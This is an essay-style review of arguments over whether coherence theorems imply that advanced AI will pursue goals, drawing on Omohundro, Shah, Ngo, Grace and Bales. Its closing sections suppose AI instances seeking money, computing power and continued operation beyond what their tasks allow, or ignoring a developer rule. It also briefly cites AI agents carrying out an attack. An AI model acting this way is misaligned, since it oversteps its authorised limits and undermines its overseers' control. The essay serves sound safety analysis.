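Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves would clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and then protect those functions from change. His example in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) is a program with two goals, playing chess and playing checkers. Before it acts, it has to decide how much each game matters, which it records in a utility function.

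Yudkowsky's version of the argument is about what people can predict. If a human can easily find trades that would leave a highly capable AI worse off with nothing in return, the process that made it so capable should already have removed that weakness. Arbital adds that perfect coherence usually takes too much computing, but that people would not notice the remaining flaws in a machine much smarter than they are.

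The full argument has four steps:

1. Unless an agent acts as if maximising expected utility, a series of choices can lead it to a sure loss.
2. Advanced AI systems will avoid sure losses of this kind.
3. They will therefore act as if maximising expected utility.
4. Agents that act this way pursue goals.

Bales sets out a similar argument and rejects each of its premises. He doubts that AI will avoid all such losses, because immunity to them has real drawbacks and modest benefits. He rejects the other premises for different reasons.

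### Do theorems support the link to losses?

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes the kind of result the argument needs, which is that an agent must be choosing dominated combinations if no consistent ranking of outcomes fits its behaviour. Thornley reviewed the theorems that writers on AI cite for this claim and concluded that none establishes it for expected utility.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What the argument still needs |
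|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected-utility maximisation exactly when they are complete, transitive, independent and continuous | A link to losses |
| Savage | A similar result, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | A link to losses |
| Dutch book | Bets can guarantee a loss to someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability | A limit on preferences as well as beliefs |
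| Complete class | A policy that no other policy dominates maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

Money-pump arguments connect preferences to losses, but they rely on further assumptions about how agents choose. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid the loss by following Thornley's rule about options it has turned down. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other conditions assume the agent has no such gaps, so Thornley thinks they fail too if gaps are possible. Bales suspects the money pump against gaps works when the aim is to predict behaviour, though he doesn't argue this in detail.

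One defender of Yudkowsky objects that his essay never mentions the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, so criticism of that theorem doesn't apply to it. The essay relies instead on cases like the hospital budget, which do connect inconsistency to waste. But the hospital administrator already wants to save as many lives as possible, so the case assumes a goal and can't explain why an agent would have one.

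Bales finds another gap in the case for continuity, the condition about small changes in probability. Suppose an AI considers infinite suffering infinitely bad. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of it, a 0.1% chance, or a one-in-a-billion chance. These payments violate continuity, and many people would find the last one foolish, but they don't add up to a sure loss because each penny removes some risk. Bales suggests dropping the condition or keeping it as a simplification. Either would repair this part of the argument, but dropping it might leave a theory too loose to predict much.

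### Any behaviour fits some utility function

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that an agent can act as if it maximises expected utility without pursuing goals in the ordinary sense. A robot that twitches on the floor is one example. We can write a utility function that gives 1 to whatever twitch the robot makes in each situation and 0 to everything else. The robot maximises this function, although it isn't trying to achieve anything.

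The same method can excuse a money pump. In Bales's example, an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. If the agent wants a banana first, a carrot second and an apple third, it gets what it wants for three pence.

So if all we know about an AI system is that it maximises expected utility, we can't rule out any behaviour. Shah adds that in a world without uncertainty, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. It would be strange if we could infer from this alone that an AI would try to take over the world.

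Richard Ngo, who also writes about AI safety, asks whether a stricter definition would help. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considers two kinds of outcome that an agent might care about:

- **Whole histories of the world.** An agent that pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, Berkeley and back may simply like histories that contain round trips. No series of choices could show that it is incoherent.
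- **The state of the world at one moment.** The round trip now looks like a waste of $150, because the agent ends where it began. But this definition also rules out sensible goals, such as writing a book that somebody reads every year for the next thousand years. No single moment need contain a record of whether that has happened.

Even by the second definition, the traveller isn't strictly incoherent, because they return older and with new memories. We ignore such differences because they don't matter to us, but no theorem shows that they can't matter to an AI. Ngo later became less confident that his two definitions are useful, though he kept to the general argument. He would rather talk openly about goal-directedness than use formal coherence to predict real behaviour, and he accepts that this is partly a matter of judgement.

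Incoherence across contexts raises the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which differences between conversations are irrelevant. For a purchasing agent, the owner can decide.

One reviewer thought Shah had answered a claim that Yudkowsky never made. According to the reviewer, Yudkowsky meant that if an agent is goal-directed, expected utility is the right way to model it. Shah does not dispute that claim, and he thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI. He denies only that the mathematics gives a reason to expect them to.

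Bales thinks the conclusion could still be useful if we knew more about the utility functions AI systems are likely to have. Suppose an AI's utility is the number of chess games it wins, with no limit on when or where it plays. It could win more games if it survived longer and had more computers, so we could predict that it would seek both. But the prediction comes mostly from the assumption about chess. We would also need to know something about the AI's beliefs, since an AI that expected computers to explode might avoid them.

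### How coherence could make goals more likely

Katja Grace, founder of AI Impacts, accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour but thinks Shah's argument proves less than many readers suppose. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she argues that a pressure can make some behaviour more likely without making any other behaviour impossible.

She also argues that an agent can look coherent from outside while its motives conflict. In her example, an assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week and upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings, so it pays $6 a week for evening access that the original membership presumably included. An observer could say that the assistant wanted this series of deals. But if it was really trying to get a good membership and save money,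 and weighed the two differently each time, it has a reason to change.

Grace compares this with two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit and talk. The other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive away once the couple agrees.

Grace expects most changes towards coherence to be small. If an agent sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, it's more likely to settle on about twelve than to start wanting some elaborate sequence of trades. The result is a less wasteful version of the original agent, which she thinks is usually more goal-directed. Similarly, a company that changes its plans with each of three chief executives gets less done than one that keeps to a single plan.

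Suppose a model has 1,000 conversations and can push some quantity up or down by one unit in each. If it pushes up in 600 and down in 400, the total rises by 200. If it always pushed up, the total would rise by 1,000, five times as much, even though the model would be no more capable in any single conversation. If the quantity were something harmful, such as the number of people misled, consistency would make the model more dangerous.

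Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, so a few hundred thousand years of evolution evidently didn't remove them. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also calls Shah's argument technically sound, but maintains that coherence and goals are connected in an important way. Another commenter replied to Grace that making expected-utility maximisation more probable doesn't help much, because the concept, at least when defined by behaviour, applies to every agent. Her point about conflicting motives partly answers this, since it concerns what produces the behaviour. But using it requires knowing an AI system's motives, and we may not be able to learn those just by observing its choices.

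### Would an incoherent agent want to change?

Grace assumes that an agent with conflicting preferences will want to reform them, but she isn't certain of it. She later asked whether such an agent has any reason, by its own standards, to reform them.

Suppose an agent finds an apple exactly as good as $1 and also exactly as good as $2. If it sells an apple for $1 and buys it back for $2, it loses a dollar through trades it considers fair. If it instead buys an apple for $1 and sells it for $2, it gains a dollar and considers those trades fair too. Its preferences therefore imply that having a dollar more is no better than having a dollar less. The same reasoning extends to everything it would exchange for money. The agent could therefore justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent.

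This doesn't seem to describe people. Someone who is slightly inconsistent about apples doesn't conclude that nothing matters, and it seems to Grace that people become more coherent over time. She wonders what pushes them in that direction and whether it would also push an AI.

An agent may also expect to lose by reforming, as in Bales's case of an agent whose reformed successor pays for what the original considers worse. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, by a pseudonymous writer, argues more broadly that intelligent systems don't have a single fixed goal and are unlikely to acquire one. In the discussion below it, the writer asks an opponent whether they would take a pill that made them maximise one simple utility function. Someone who would refuse can understand why an AI with many shifting values might also refuse. Another participant replies that such an AI could still build a separate system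 with a fixed goal, just as humans could.

An owner who prefers more money to less has a reason to fix an inconsistent AI system, even if the system has no reason to fix itself. In Grace's example, someone refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and their AI then buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI may be coherent by itself, but it and its owner together have wasted $2.

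### Who notices losses across contexts?

Grace describes three ways coherence could be rewarded: agents may make themselves more coherent, the people or processes that make them may favour coherence, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Isolation affects each of these differently.

Self-reform requires an agent to notice a conflict, care about it and be able to change. An isolated instance of a model can do this within a conversation. If it is about to buy back something it has just sold, it can see both trades in the conversation. If another instance made the first sale, this one can't see the conflict. Even if someone told it about the conflict, it could change only its own choice, because it normally can't retrain the network that all the instances use.

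Competition selects against inconsistency only when the same party accumulates the losses. An owner whose instances waste money on circular swaps falls behind a rival whose instances don't. When the swaps are for different owners, no owner falls behind, so competition doesn't favour a more consistent model.

A model's developers can push it to be more coherent even when no instance detects an inconsistency, because they can compare conversations and retrain the network. But they'll change only what they measure or hear about. They may never notice a purchasing agent that pays a little too much in half its conversations.

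### What training rewards

Training could remove an inconsistency across contexts without linking the contexts. Suppose the assistant that paid $50 to save an hour by train but refused to pay $10 to save an hour by plane is trained by its developer with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring choices more likely. Each booking's score is the value of any time saved minus the extra fare, so refusing to pay extra always scores zero.

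| Value of an hour used for scoring | Score for taking the train | Score for taking the flight | Choices that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 for both bookings | −$20 | +$20 | Refuse the train, take the flight |
| $80 for the train, $5 for the flight | +$30 | −$5 | Take the train, refuse the flight |
| Nothing for time or money | $0 | $0 | None |

If the developer scores every choice using a single value of $30 for time, the model learns to choose consistently, even though each score depends on only one conversation. Both original choices are wrong by that standard, so training can correct them separately. Training pushes the model towards the developer's standard, and consistency is a side effect. A model that always overvalued time would be consistent but would still lose points.

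If the people who score the bookings don't share a standard, training can produce the inconsistency that wastes the traveller's money. If the scores ignore time and money, training doesn't push the model toward a consistent trade-off between them.

A combined score can reveal waste even if the developer has no view about what an hour is worth. It's also the more natural way to catch problems that only show up across conversations, such as duplicate purchases.

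In response to Shah's objection, one commenter on his post argues that reinforcement learning usually scores agents on results, so it penalises an agent that keeps returning to where it started and won't leave it with an enormous preference for histories that contain circular trades. The commenter cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a case in which AI agents carried a plan through instead of making arbitrary choices from one moment to the next.

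Someone else replied that this argument has two parts: that the agent cares about results, and that a highly capable agent that cares about results will behave dangerously. Coherence alone doesn't establish the first part, but training might, especially when it rewards a model for reaching an answer that a program can check. Shah similarly accepts that there are strong arguments for expecting a system trained to maximise reward to have goals.

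The training argument is persuasive for behavior that the score covers. If each score covers one task run, a circle of trades within a run lowers that run's score, but a circle spread across three separate runs doesn't lower any score unless the scores share a standard or the developer adds up the results. The Hugging Face case provides little evidence about isolated contexts, because the agents were exchanging messages.

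### Bales's weaker conclusion

Bales rejects the original argument but proposes a weaker one, that the risk of exploitation is likely to push AI towards acting like an expected-utility maximiser, though perhaps not very far. The push should be stronger in situations that the AI often meets, and strongest where the risk is serious. He adds that today's developers improve their systems in a training environment, so we might expect AI to act most like an expected-utility maximiser in similar environments.

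This would leave an AI coherent in some places and not in others. A shop's assistant that handles refunds every day, for customers who keep trying for a better deal, should become more consistent about refunds than about questions customers rarely ask. The travel assistant is an intermediate case. It makes many bookings, but the railway and the airline aren't trying to exploit it, so the pressure to be consistent depends on whether the owner checks the total.

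Current systems fit this pattern fairly well. AISI's testers found one model much harder to misuse for biology than for other harmful purposes, and the AI running Anthropic's shop became strict about discounts but generous with refunds. Both examples have other possible explanations.

Exploitation also doesn't necessarily lead an agent to develop its own goals. A shop can stop customers from collecting repeated refunds by having its payment software enforce a limit. This makes the shop and its assistant together behave more coherently, without giving the assistant any new goals.

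Bales recommends using several models of advanced AI, because each leaves a lot out. Expected utility may describe a trading agent well in its usual market, while a looser idea of goals, or game theory, may be more useful elsewhere.

### A different utility function in each context

If the pressure to be coherent across contexts is weak, a model might have a separate utility function in each context. An online essay argues that we should expect this of AI agents. In the standard theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome, u(outcome). The essay proposes u(outcome, context), so an agent may value the same outcome differently in different contexts. A fixed utility function is the special case in which the context makes no difference.

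The essay relies partly on a counting argument. Three options can be ranked in six ways without ties. If an agent can rank them differently in each of ten contexts, there are 6¹⁰ possible combinations, or about 60 million, and only six of them use the same ranking throughout. An agent whose rankings were chosen at random would almost certainly have different rankings in different contexts.

The calculation is right, but we can infer little from it about a trained model. The same network handles every context, and training it to prefer one option in some conversations often changes what it prefers in others. Similar rankings may therefore be much more likely than the count suggests.

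The essay's other, stronger argument compares two agents that have to go from A to D through B and C. One wants to reach D from the start and plans the whole route. The other wants B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. They make the same journey, so they would get the same score on any measure based on it. But they may behave very differently if someone puts them at an unfamiliar point E. The planner could look for a way to D, while the other agent has no established preference there. Good performance in training is therefore compatible with either kind of agent.

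*Contra "Strong Coherence"* supports a similar picture, in which values are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. One commenter agreed but argued that these influences could still amount to goals, which would become more coherent as they stopped interfering with one another. The agent would remove conflicts over things it cared about without ever adopting one utility function for everything. The original poster was reluctant to call such an agent goal-directed, because it might behave quite differently from a true maximiser in extreme situations.

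Another commenter thought that language models trained only to predict text may already be coherent in this sense, because what a model does in one context doesn't interfere with what it does in another. The lack of interference lasts only while the contexts stay isolated, because two instances that spend from the same account can interfere with each other however well each predicts text. The commenter also expected reinforcement learning to give models narrower aims than text prediction does.

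### Competence without a shared goal

An agent can competently pursue a different goal in each context. Suppose a company runs 100 instances of a model and gives each a different task, such as negotiating a lease or finding a fault in a program. No single set of preferences needs to explain all 100 results. But within its run, each instance may plan, recover from setbacks and reject actions that would waste its resources. The pressure for coherence is strong within a run because each step starts from the results of the last one and the same text records every step.

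A lack of pressure to be consistent across contexts therefore does not show that a model is undirected. The model as a whole may not be goal-directed, but a single instance can still steer effectively towards one outcome for as long as its run lasts. A long run with access to money or software gives it time to do a lot of damage.

Different goals may also lead to similar behaviour. In one online exchange, a participant argued that an AI with a new goal in every session would be almost as dangerous as one with a permanent goal. Money, information and continued operation are useful for nearly any task, so each instance could independently decide to seek them. If 90 of the 100 instances tried to get more computing power than their tasks allowed, the company would face consistent behaviour even though the instances shared no final goal and never communicated.

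The other participant thought that temporary goals would make AI much safer if developers could choose them. Developers could then tell every instance never to do anything that its creators would forbid if they fully understood it, and to put this rule ahead of its task. This needs a different kind of consistency, because the instances could have 100 incompatible goals but would all have to give the rule the same priority. If one in a hundred ignored the rule, isolation would stop that instance from recruiting the others but wouldn't undo what it did in its own run.
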